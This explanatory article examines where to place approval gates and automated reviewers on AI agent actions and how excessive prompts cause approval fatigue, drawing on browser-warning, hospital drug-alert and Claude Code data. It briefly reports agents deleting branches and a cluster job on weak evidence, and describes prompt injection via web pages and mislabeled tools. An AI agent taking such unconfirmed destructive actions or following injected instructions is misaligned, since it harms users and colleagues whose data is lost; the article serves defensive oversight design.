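# Where to place safety gates on AI agent actions, and how too many gates cause alert fatigue

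## Gates on agent actions and the four questions that set their weight

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools as well as through text. Given a task in ordinary language, it can run commands, edit files, send messages, move money and delete data, often over many steps without supervision. A gate is a check that an action must pass before it takes effect. The check may be a person clicking "allow", a second AI model judging the action safe, or just a rule written in advance that the action must match. Anyone who builds or deploys an agent has to decide which actions get a gate and how heavy each gate should be. A misread instruction can wipe out a database if there are too few gates, but if there are too many, the people who answer them stop reading and approve dangerous actions along with harmless ones.

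### The path of a tool call

The language model inside an agent acts by writing requests that ordinary software carries out. Each structured request, known as a tool call, names a tool and gives its arguments, according to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. The software runs the tool and sends back the result. The model then reads the result and either makes another tool call or gives a final answer.

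A gate is a check between an agent's request for an action and the execution of that action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked the company's programming agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work within a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, constructed a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete them. When the model had written that command, it was still only text and every branch still existed. The application could run the command, reject it or show it to someone first.

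Some tools leave no such interval. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and a developer's application normally receives these calls only after they have finished. The developer can choose whether to enable each tool but cannot approve individual calls.

An agent's call may go through several checks before it runs. Anthropic documents their order for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the software behind Claude Code. A hook, which is code the developer writes, runs first and can block the call. Deny rules come next and apply even if the session is set to run without prompts. Ask rules then send the call for confirmation. After that, the software applies the session's permission mode, a general setting for how much it approves without asking, and then the allow rules, which let a class of actions run without a prompt. If none of these steps settles the call,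 it goes to the developer's own approval function, which can ask a person. Safety checks placed only in that function therefore miss any call that a broad allow rule has already approved.

A program that runs overnight has nobody to prompt, so its developers must build the approval step themselves. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, uses the example of a course tool about to publish a quiz. In this design, a person's approval covers only publishing that quiz to a set group of students at set opening hours. The software computes a digest of what the person saw, which is a short code that changes if any detail changes. The approval can be used only once and expires after fifteen minutes. Just before execution, the software checks that the facts are still the same, since otherwise the agent could carry out something the person didn't approve. Afterwards, the software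 records what changed, because the agent's own account is not proof.

### The range of gates

The lightest option is to run the action and log it, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for web searches and file reads. Logging doesn't prevent the action, so it suits actions whose damage someone can repair later. A slightly heavier option is to notify the user of what the agent is doing while it continues, and the guide suggests giving the user perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. UT Austin reserves notification for changes that are visible to others but easy to reverse, such as a draft code change that colleagues haven't accepted yet.

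An automated reviewer is a separate model that allows or blocks an action in place of a person. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. In August 2026, it replaced the prompt before each action as the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

An approval prompt requires one person to allow or refuse one action. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, which is weaker than requiring approval for every call. UT Austin assigns exact human approval to consequential effects on the outside world: emails, grades, and the deployment of new software. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), proposes varying the prompt with the action, with a choice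 between approving and rejecting for simple actions, a chance to edit complex plans, and a written justification where the risk is high.

UT Austin calls for two people to approve deleting data or replacing a system's master key. The alternative is a "break-glass" procedure, an emergency override with stricter identity checks, fuller logs and a review afterwards. Outright refusal is a heavier gate still, because nobody can approve the action through the agent. Dayos, a Singapore automation company among IMDA's case studies, does not let its IT agent carry out production deployments or security changes. Refusal takes no reviewer's time while the agent runs, but a person then has to do the work.

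A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. Like a gate, it constrains the agent, but it does so without evaluating individual actions.

### Four questions about an action

How heavy a gate an action needs depends on what external effect it has, how much harm it could do to others, how reversible it is and how good the evidence behind it is.

An external effect is a change outside the agent's own workspace. Sending an email has an external effect, but saving it as a draft does not. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of agents built on small language models, puts these two actions in different risk tiers. It assigns a tier to the whole call, including its arguments, rather than to the tool's name. The same delete tool can remove a few filtered records or, if the filter is left off, all of them.

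Harm to others is loss that falls on people who neither gave the task nor approved the action. Deleting a shared branch can destroy a colleague's work, while deleting a scratch file that the agent made an hour ago harms nobody else. Harm to others needs its own question because a user can accept a risk to their own files but not to a colleague's. Published schemes often don't ask about it separately. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026), for example, sorts actions by reversibility and "impact", where impact combines the user's own losses with everyone else's.

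Reversibility covers whether anyone can undo an action and how much time, money or effort that would take. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, and can reschedule them after an error, with one that emails outside parties. It adds that a change may become hard to reverse once it triggers obligations, as a contract or a sale does. The command alone may not show how reversible an action is. *POLAR* (2026) proposes a gate that judges reversibility before execution, using a hand-written catalogue of how each data-changing tool's effects might be reversed. Because the catalogue is written by hand, people can inspect its assumptions, but these may still be wrong.

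Evidence quality is how strong the grounds are for believing that someone authorised the action, that its target is the right one and that the facts behind it are true. In another incident from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computing cluster. The agent looked up the cluster's jobs, picked the closest match by name and tried to delete it. If the user had given the job's number, the agent would have had far better evidence for the same command. The branch deletion had the same weakness, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

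A tool's description is also evidence of its risk, but it is sometimes unreliable. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool can carry labels that declare it read-only or destructive, and applications use them mostly to decide when to show a confirmation prompt. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post warns that an untrusted server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The standard treats a tool with no labels as potentially destructive. The post adds that risk depends on what else the agent can do in the same session. Sending a message is riskier once the agent has read both private files and a stranger's web page, since the page may contain instructions that the model follows.

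Using any one of the four questions alone would put some gates in the wrong place. Nobody can recall a sent email, but one confirming lunch with a colleague hardly needs review. An online shop can reverse a price change in seconds, but if the new price was too high, the shop still has to find and refund customers who overpaid before anyone noticed. In IMDA's example, moving a meeting looks minor because the agent can move it back. *Do I Need the Cloud?* puts moving a meeting and notifying the attendees in the same tier as emailing outsiders. The two classifications are compatible because IMDA's is based on whether the change can be undone, while the paper's is based on who sees it. Good evidence isn't enough either, because clear proof that a manager ordered the deletion of a customer database doesn't reduce the harm to customers if the order was a mistake.

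When the answers to the four questions are uncertain, choosing the heavier gate is reasonable for a single tool. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) adopts this rule for borderline tools, on the ground that too high a label "only adds an authorization gate". Over thousands of actions, however, somebody may have to answer all those added gates, and the extra work is no longer negligible.

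### Misses, false alarms and rare dangers

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and a reviewer (a person or a model) checks every action.

| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 108 | 9,892 | 10,000 |

The miss rate (or false negative rate) is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer lets through, here two out of ten, or 20%. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops, here 80%. The false-alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops, here 100 out of 9,990, or about 1%. Because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to one, even this low false-alarm rate means that only eight of the 108 stops involve any danger.

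That imbalance also makes it hard to judge reviewers by how often they approve. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of actions, while someone who clicks "allow" without looking approves 100%. IMDA advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions, and to treat a low rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. But attentive reviewers will also have a low rate when dangerous actions are rare. Anthropic's report that Claude Code users accept 93% of manual prompts is hard to interpret for the same reason. To tell whether users were reading the prompts, we would need to know how many of the proposed actions were dangerous and how many of those the users stopped.

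Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a prompt on every call would appear about 125 times for each irreversible action. Whether an action can be reversed doesn't determine whether it is dangerous, however. The figures are also uncertain, because Claude classified the calls and privacy rules kept Anthropic from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Coding tasks with long runs of file edits weigh heavily in the sample, so an agent that spends its day writing to customers would presumably have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

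### Attention as the scarce resource

Every approval prompt uses some of a person's limited attention. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in practical use as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users limit what it could access, and 14 let them write rules for it. They note that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts.

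People who see many alerts that rarely matter pay less attention to each one. This is called alert fatigue, or approval fatigue when the alerts are approval prompts. Over-gating means gating so many harmless actions that reviewers pay less attention to the dangerous ones. Adding a gate can therefore cause reviewers to catch a smaller share of the dangerous actions at existing gates.

Wang and colleagues conclude that no existing type of mechanism combines low user burden with strong security guarantees. They also argue that human participation is still essential, partly because every system in their survey kept people involved and none relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That last observation is weaker evidence now that Claude Code has made automated review its default, four months after the survey. The trade-off between user burden and security remains, because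 an automated reviewer saves attention only by letting through some actions that no person has read.

In the hypothetical set of 10,000 actions, ten of which are dangerous, a person spending ten seconds on each prompt would need almost 28 hours to review them all. If rules and automated checks decided 9,500 of them, the same person could spend a minute on each of the remaining 500 and finish in a little over eight hours. However, any dangerous action that the checks wrongly approved would go ahead without human review.

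## Browser security warnings and hospital alerts

Long before AI agents existed, web browsers warned people about suspicious sites, and prescribing software warned them about risky drug orders. These warnings work much like approval prompts, because the software stops and a person decides whether to continue. Researchers have records of millions of these decisions. People ignored some warnings almost every time and heeded others most of the time.

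### Browser warnings

Early laboratory studies suggested that users were careless with browser warnings. In a 2006 experiment, 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through a warning without reading it, and only one could later describe its content. Laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem because participants often feel safe or want to finish the experiment. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) therefore measured how people responded to warnings during ordinary browsing.

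The researchers recorded 25.4 million warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox during May and June 2013. They used telemetry, the usage statistics that a browser sends to its maker if the user agrees. A malware warning appears when a site may install harmful software, and a phishing warning appears when a site may be a fake built to steal passwords. An SSL warning appears when the browser cannot verify the site's certificate, the file that proves its identity. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that users bypassed to reach the site.

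| Warning | Click-through rate, Firefox | Click-through rate, Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded most warnings of every kind except Chrome's SSL warning, which they bypassed seven times out of ten. False alarms partly explain this pattern. Both browsers' malware and phishing warnings relied on a list with a negligible false-alarm rate, so users who heeded them were almost always right. SSL warnings often appear because a site's owner misconfigured the certificate, and earlier research found such false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular SSL sites.

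Users bypassed SSL warnings twice as often in Chrome as in Firefox, and false alarms do not obviously explain the gap, since both browsers check certificates on the same web. One difference is that Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a certificate, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one badly configured site but visits another nine times. With the same behaviour, that person bypasses one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) and nine of ten in Chrome (90%). Chrome also refused to open some important sites, such as PayPal, when their certificates were bad, so its figures left out the warnings users were most likely to heed. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this exclusion could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. Firefox's warning also looked more alarming, with a picture of a policeman. The data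 cannot separate these causes, and the Firefox figure comes from a small sample of people using pre-release versions.

Extra clicks seem to have had little effect on whether users bypassed warnings. Chrome users bypassed SSL warnings more often than Firefox users, and needed one click to do so rather than three. But they also bypassed malware and phishing warnings more often, even though these took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox. Of the people who opened Firefox's final confirmation box, 85% went on to confirm. Akhawe and Felt suggest that users decide once, when they first see the warning, and that further clicks rarely change their minds. Adding an "are you sure?" box after an approval prompt would therefore probably provide little extra protection.

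Users who bypassed Chrome's SSL warning decided faster than those who turned back. Of those who bypassed it, 47% clicked within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds. Speed also varied with how common the error was. The most common error, a certificate from an unknown issuer, made up 56% of the warnings. Users bypassed it 82% of the time, and about half of those bypasses came within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 18% of the warnings. Users bypassed these 57% of the time, and half of those bypasses came within 2.7 seconds. This fits the idea that people pay less attention to warnings they see often, but does not prove it, because users may also have had more reason to think the most common error was harmless.

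In *The Approval Prompt Nobody Reads*, a blog post about agents, Pan uses the 70% figure and the short click times to argue that people stop reading any prompt that appears often. Pan leaves out the five warnings that most users heeded. A fast click is also weak evidence of inattention, since someone who recognises the warning on their employer's internal site may need only a second to decide correctly.

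### Drug alerts

Prescribing software checks each order against the patient's allergies, other medicines and test results, and interrupts the prescriber if it finds a conflict. The prescriber can usually override the alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts.

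Many of those overrides were good decisions. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors checked overrides against guidelines and patient records, and they judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. In one set of outpatient data, reviewers approved of 92% of the overrides of allergy alerts but only 12% of the overrides of drug interaction alerts. A doctor may know, for example, that a patient has taken a drug safely for years despite an "allergy" on the record. Five of the 23 studies looked at injuries caused by drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more such injuries. An override rate on its own can't distinguish good decisions from careless ones, and neither can the rate at which a user approves an agent's actions.

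*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined why clinicians override alerts. The study analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, meaning reminders that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference.

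These are correlations, and clinicians with many reminders per visit may differ in other ways from those with few. The drug alerts showed a similar pattern for repeats, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so acceptance had little room to fall further and the result was statistically uncertain.

### Habituation, false alarms and overload

Alert fatigue covers at least three mechanisms, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

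Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. It can happen even if every alert is correct, because people stop noticing something that always looks the same. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. They looked for the same decline in six new reminders and found it only in one for flu vaccination. The more likely cause there was that patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation. Where it occurs, the remedy is to change how the alert looks or retire old alerts.

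People also learn from false alarms. If an alert is nearly always wrong, ignoring it is partly rational. Let p be the probability that a prompt concerns a dangerous action, L the loss if that action goes ahead, and r the effort of reading the prompt. Even if reading always reveals the danger, it is worth doing only when pL is greater than r. If one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous action and each takes ten seconds to read, a user spends 10,000 seconds, or almost three hours, reading for each dangerous action found. A user who could repair the damage in an hour is better off not reading. This calculation is misleading when the loss falls on someone else, because users who count only their own time will stop reading even if a customer could lose far more.

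Changing an alert's colour cannot correct this response for long, because users will soon learn that the new version is usually wrong too. Designers have to remove the false alarms, either by checking more facts before the alert appears or by not repeating a question the user has already answered. Otherwise, users may turn the alerts off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of patient monitoring, describes staff who deliberately disabled alarms after too many false ones.

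Overload occurs when someone has more to judge than their time and concentration allow. Unlike a learned response to false alarms, it can affect people who know that every alert is important. The fall in acceptance with each extra reminder per visit fits overload well. The remedy is to present fewer decisions at once, simplify each one, or give reviewers more time. The result on repeated reminders is harder to classify. Ancker and colleagues count it as overload because clinicians must spend effort sorting useful reminders from useless ones, but clinicians may also have learned that repeats rarely contain anything new. Showing fewer repeats would help in either case.

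### Attempts to cut or tier the alerts

If false alarms and overload cause most of the problem, removing the less important alerts should make people respond better to the rest. A hospital in Baltimore tried this in 2014 by switching off all alerts for intermediate-severity drug interactions and keeping those for severe ones. The share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, according to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019). Among orders with a single alert, the number of interaction alerts dropped from 19,217 to 4,461, and the share that prescribers accepted rose from 2.1% to 3.9%.

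That rise may not reflect any change in attention. If prescribers had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and about 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would have produced the same figures. Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. These results are evidence against the idea that removing some gates automatically makes people more careful at the others, although prescribers still faced many alerts after the change. The study did not measure harm to patients.

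*The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring harm. In this randomised trial, nine Dutch intensive care units switched in random order to software that displayed only high-risk drug interaction alerts. Among 9,887 patients, staff gave 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations per 1,000 drug doses, after adjustment for differences between units and patients. This is the best evidence that a short list of relevant alerts can change what people do. But only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so in the other four the trial added alerts. The 12% fall is also in high-risk combinations rather than injuries, and most of those combinations may not have injured anyone.

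Tiering keeps more of the alerts but varies how forcefully the software presents them. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) examined past hospital records and found that prescribers complied with interaction alerts more often when the software tiered them. The study was not a randomised trial, so something other than the tiers may have caused the difference. Higher compliance also doesn't prove that prescribers were reading more carefully, because an alert that nobody can override would raise it too.

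Alerts labeled severe can still be inaccurate. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts in the "very severe" category. A single pairing of blood-thinning drugs accounted for half of the alerts. The software compared prescriptions over too long a period and did not account for facts about the patient, so it often warned of a serious danger that wasn't present. When pharmacists reviewed the overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. By contrast, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that prescribers in primary care practices accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts from a set already screened to remove unimportant ones. Differences between the two settings may explain some of that gap.

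Making an alert very hard to override can itself cause harm. In a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, doctors who tried to combine the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic met a "nearly hard stop". After 57.2% of these alerts, doctors responded as intended and did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the control group. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that its review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had gone without a drug they needed, though none came to harm. Four delays is a notable number because only 342 alerts fired during the whole trial.

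Downgrading an alert also makes people less likely to respond to it. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* compared alerts that interrupted clinicians with alerts that only appeared on the screen, and clinicians responded to the interrupting ones far more often. A designer who changes a gate from "ask" to "notify" should expect most people to miss the notice, and should make the change only where a miss is tolerable.

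### Approval prompts compared with earlier warnings

The reasoning about false alarms carries over to agents most directly, because it depends on how often prompts matter, not what they are about. The problem is probably worse for agents, because an approval prompt often appears only because the action is of a certain type, such as running a command, while browser warnings and drug alerts appear when software detects a specific sign of trouble.

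Approval prompts also come faster. In the 2013 study, Chrome browsers that showed any SSL warnings averaged fewer than four in about a month, while an agent can produce dozens of approval prompts in a single coding task. Overload is therefore a greater risk with agents, and habituation may be too. The Ancker results do not settle whether habituation matters at this pace, because each clinician saw a given reminder at most a few times a day. Reviewers' catch rate does decline during coding sessions, but that does not establish habituation as the cause.

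Prompts often interrupt users in the middle of another task. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. Someone who has given work to an agent so they can do something else is in much the same position. One remedy is to hold less urgent approvals until the agent reaches a natural stopping point, if it can safely continue without them.

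Hospital alerts and agent prompts differ most in what people know when they decide. A doctor who overrides an allergy alert can draw on medical training and the patient's history, which is why so many overrides are appropriate. The user of a coding agent may see a long command that they did not write and cannot interpret. The high rates of appropriate overrides in hospitals are therefore not evidence that most quick approvals of an agent's commands are equally well informed. A link to an explanation will not help much, because users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings. The prompt itself has to include a plain description of what will change and whether anyone can undo it.

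Technical skill may not make users more careful either, which matters because programmers are among the main users of agents. In the browser study, Linux users bypassed Firefox's phishing warnings 34.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. However, Linux use is only a rough proxy for skill, and the pattern did not hold for every warning.

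Firefox's remembered exceptions and an agent's allow rules both prevent repeated questions. A Firefox exception covers one certificate on one site, so the question would be the same on the next visit. But an allow rule for a delete command may cover thousands of different files, including some the user has never considered. Approving an agent's prompts can have different consequences even when the prompts look the same, so an allow rule, like a risk tier, has to depend on the command's arguments.

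## Claude Code's prompt before every action

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the user's own computer. It can read and edit files, use the network and run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the agent could read files freely at launch, but it generally needed the user's approval each time it wrote a file, ran a command or reached the network. Anthropic exempted a few commands it considered safe, such as `echo`, which prints text, and `cat`, which displays a file.

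Anthropic relied on approval prompts in Claude Code because it expected users to understand them. Most were developers who could read shell commands and knew that `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it. Even so, Anthropic reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks. The company took a different approach with Cowork, its agent for general office work, because it didn't expect those users to be able to judge a command.

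The rule was based on the type of action and left out most of what makes an action dangerous. Claude Code prompted the user before changing a line in a file that the user could restore in seconds, just as it did before deleting a live customer database. Anthropic says most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

### Approval rates

Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of prompts in its March 2026 figures and 97% in its August figures. Newer models may have proposed fewer unwanted actions, so the increase doesn't prove that users had become more careless. The user base had also changed, doubling between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic.

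The August announcement compares these prompts with plan mode, in which Claude Code studies the task, writes a plan, and normally can't edit the user's source code until the user approves the plan. Users reject 39% of plans, which Anthropic presents as a sign that they examine plans more closely than individual actions.

The comparison shows that users will object when they can judge what they are shown, but rejecting a plan rarely prevents harm. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user can approve the plan and let the agent proceed, approve it and review each edit, or select "No, keep planning" and say what to change. Rejecting a plan is therefore more like returning a draft with comments than refusing a dangerous command. A plan also arrives before the work starts and is written in ordinary language. For these reasons alone, users could reject far more plans than commands, even if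 they read both with equal care.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time.

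About 77% of the same people said they checked more carefully when the agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If these answers are accurate, users already do some of the sorting that the prompts don't do, but people tend to overstate their own diligence.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

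Developers who reviewed their agents' code carefully were not reliably more careful with these prompts. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve something without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more prompts.

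Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of code changes, were less likely to carelessly approve four types of sensitive action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a prompt showing exactly what will change could help people who are willing to look.

### Ways around the prompt

According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule, which lets matching shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules were narrow, but 5% of users let the agent run any shell command, and another 43% had rules such as "allow anything that starts with `python`". The `python` rule is broader than it looks, because a Python program can do almost anything the agent could, including deleting files or sending them to a stranger.

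Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that let arbitrary code through; in the second, about a quarter of all active users wrote such a rule. Either way, the practice was common, and Anthropic says it was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

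Others turned the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, even though its command is named `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. 62% of users had at some point used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

The 97% approval rate excludes actions that these workarounds let run without a prompt. Users must therefore have stopped less than 3% of all the agent's actions at a prompt.

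People sometimes prefer to be asked before an agent acts, rather than grant it broad permissions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. One group wrote standing rules for an agent that handled everyday tasks, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules.

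Yan's participants wrote rules about consequences they could picture, before the agent had interrupted them. A Claude Code user may write a rule mid-task to stop an interruption, and that rule names a command. This could explain why the two groups chose so differently, though they also differed in their work and experience with agents. Choosing "ask" didn't protect Yan's participants very well. In the group with standing rules, agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond the assigned task, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked.

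### Watching and interrupting

Someone who has turned off the prompts can still watch the agent and stop it. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that experienced users approved actions automatically more often and also interrupted the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in Claude Code about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

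Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company notes other possible causes. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction, and new users approved individual actions partly because the product required it by default.

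Users interrupt mainly to steer the work, so the interruption rates are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was to prevent damage. Wu and colleagues also asked developers why they stepped in, and 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

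Watching the agent also works badly against a single irreversible action. A user has time to stop an agent that goes wrong over ten minutes, but a delete command may finish before anyone reads it. Anthropic later acknowledged that watching requires users who are technical and attentive enough to notice a problem, and that noticing one gets harder as commands grow more complicated or several agents work at once.

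The same study's estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible comes from its public API data, not from Claude Code, so combining it with Claude Code's approval rates would not give a reliable estimate of how many irreversible actions users approve without scrutiny. In the API data, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

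### A dangerous command in one prompt

None of these figures measures how often people catch bad actions. Approval can rise because people have stopped checking or because they have correctly learned that the agent is reliable. The same ambiguity affects *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code submitted by agents to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Over roughly the same months, the approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell.

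Yu and colleagues think declining scrutiny is the more likely explanation, since reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting just as closely. But careful reviewers would also comment less on better code, and the study didn't measure code quality. To separate the explanations, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer.

Anthropic created such cases in an experiment. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

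The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%). Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 937 (89%).

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's catch rate did not change with session length.

This fall is the most direct evidence so far that approval prompts cause fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they are more likely to be among those who had already seen 50. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the dangerous command would appear. If the timing wasn't random, some of the fall could be due to a larger share of fast clickers in the later group. The result also doesn't show whether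 the cause was habituation, learning from false alarms or overload, since all three would make people do worse after a long run of harmless prompts.

Fatigue during the session cannot explain most of the misses, because testers who saw the dangerous command early still missed it about 83% of the time. They may have been in the habit of clicking "allow" from their own work, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared what happened in a test environment. Showing them fewer prompts would at best have kept the catch rate near 17%. That is more than three times the rate among testers who saw the command late, but most dangerous commands would still have got through.

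### Adding a person to the automated reviewer

The testers and the automated reviewer judged the same commands, so their decisions can be compared directly. Anthropic gives the totals and the cases where only one of the two stopped the command. The other numbers come from subtracting these figures.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
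| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the automated reviewer could stop a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. The automated reviewer alone caught 89.0%, so adding a person who answered every prompt would have raised the catch rate by just over half a percentage point. Adding the automated reviewer to a person would have raised it by 76 percentage points.

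The testers were least useful on the commands the automated reviewer missed. They caught 6 of those 116, or about 5%, compared with almost 15% of the commands it blocked. If their mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16. Some commands probably look harmless to both people and models. A second check adds most when it uses information the first one lacks, and here both were judging whether a command looked dangerous.

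The table is also relevant to a common design in which the automated reviewer asks a person to decide on a suspicious action instead of blocking it. Of the 937 commands that the automated reviewer blocked, testers had approved 800. If it had referred all 937 to the testers and they had answered the same way, 85% of these dangerous commands would have gone ahead. People would presumably be more careful if they were told that another check had found a problem, especially if this happened rarely. Anthropic's experiment did not test that, so it provides little evidence of how well a person performs when asked only a few important questions.

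### How well the result applies to real use

The testers had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own code. A developer protecting a year of work might catch many more dangerous commands. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

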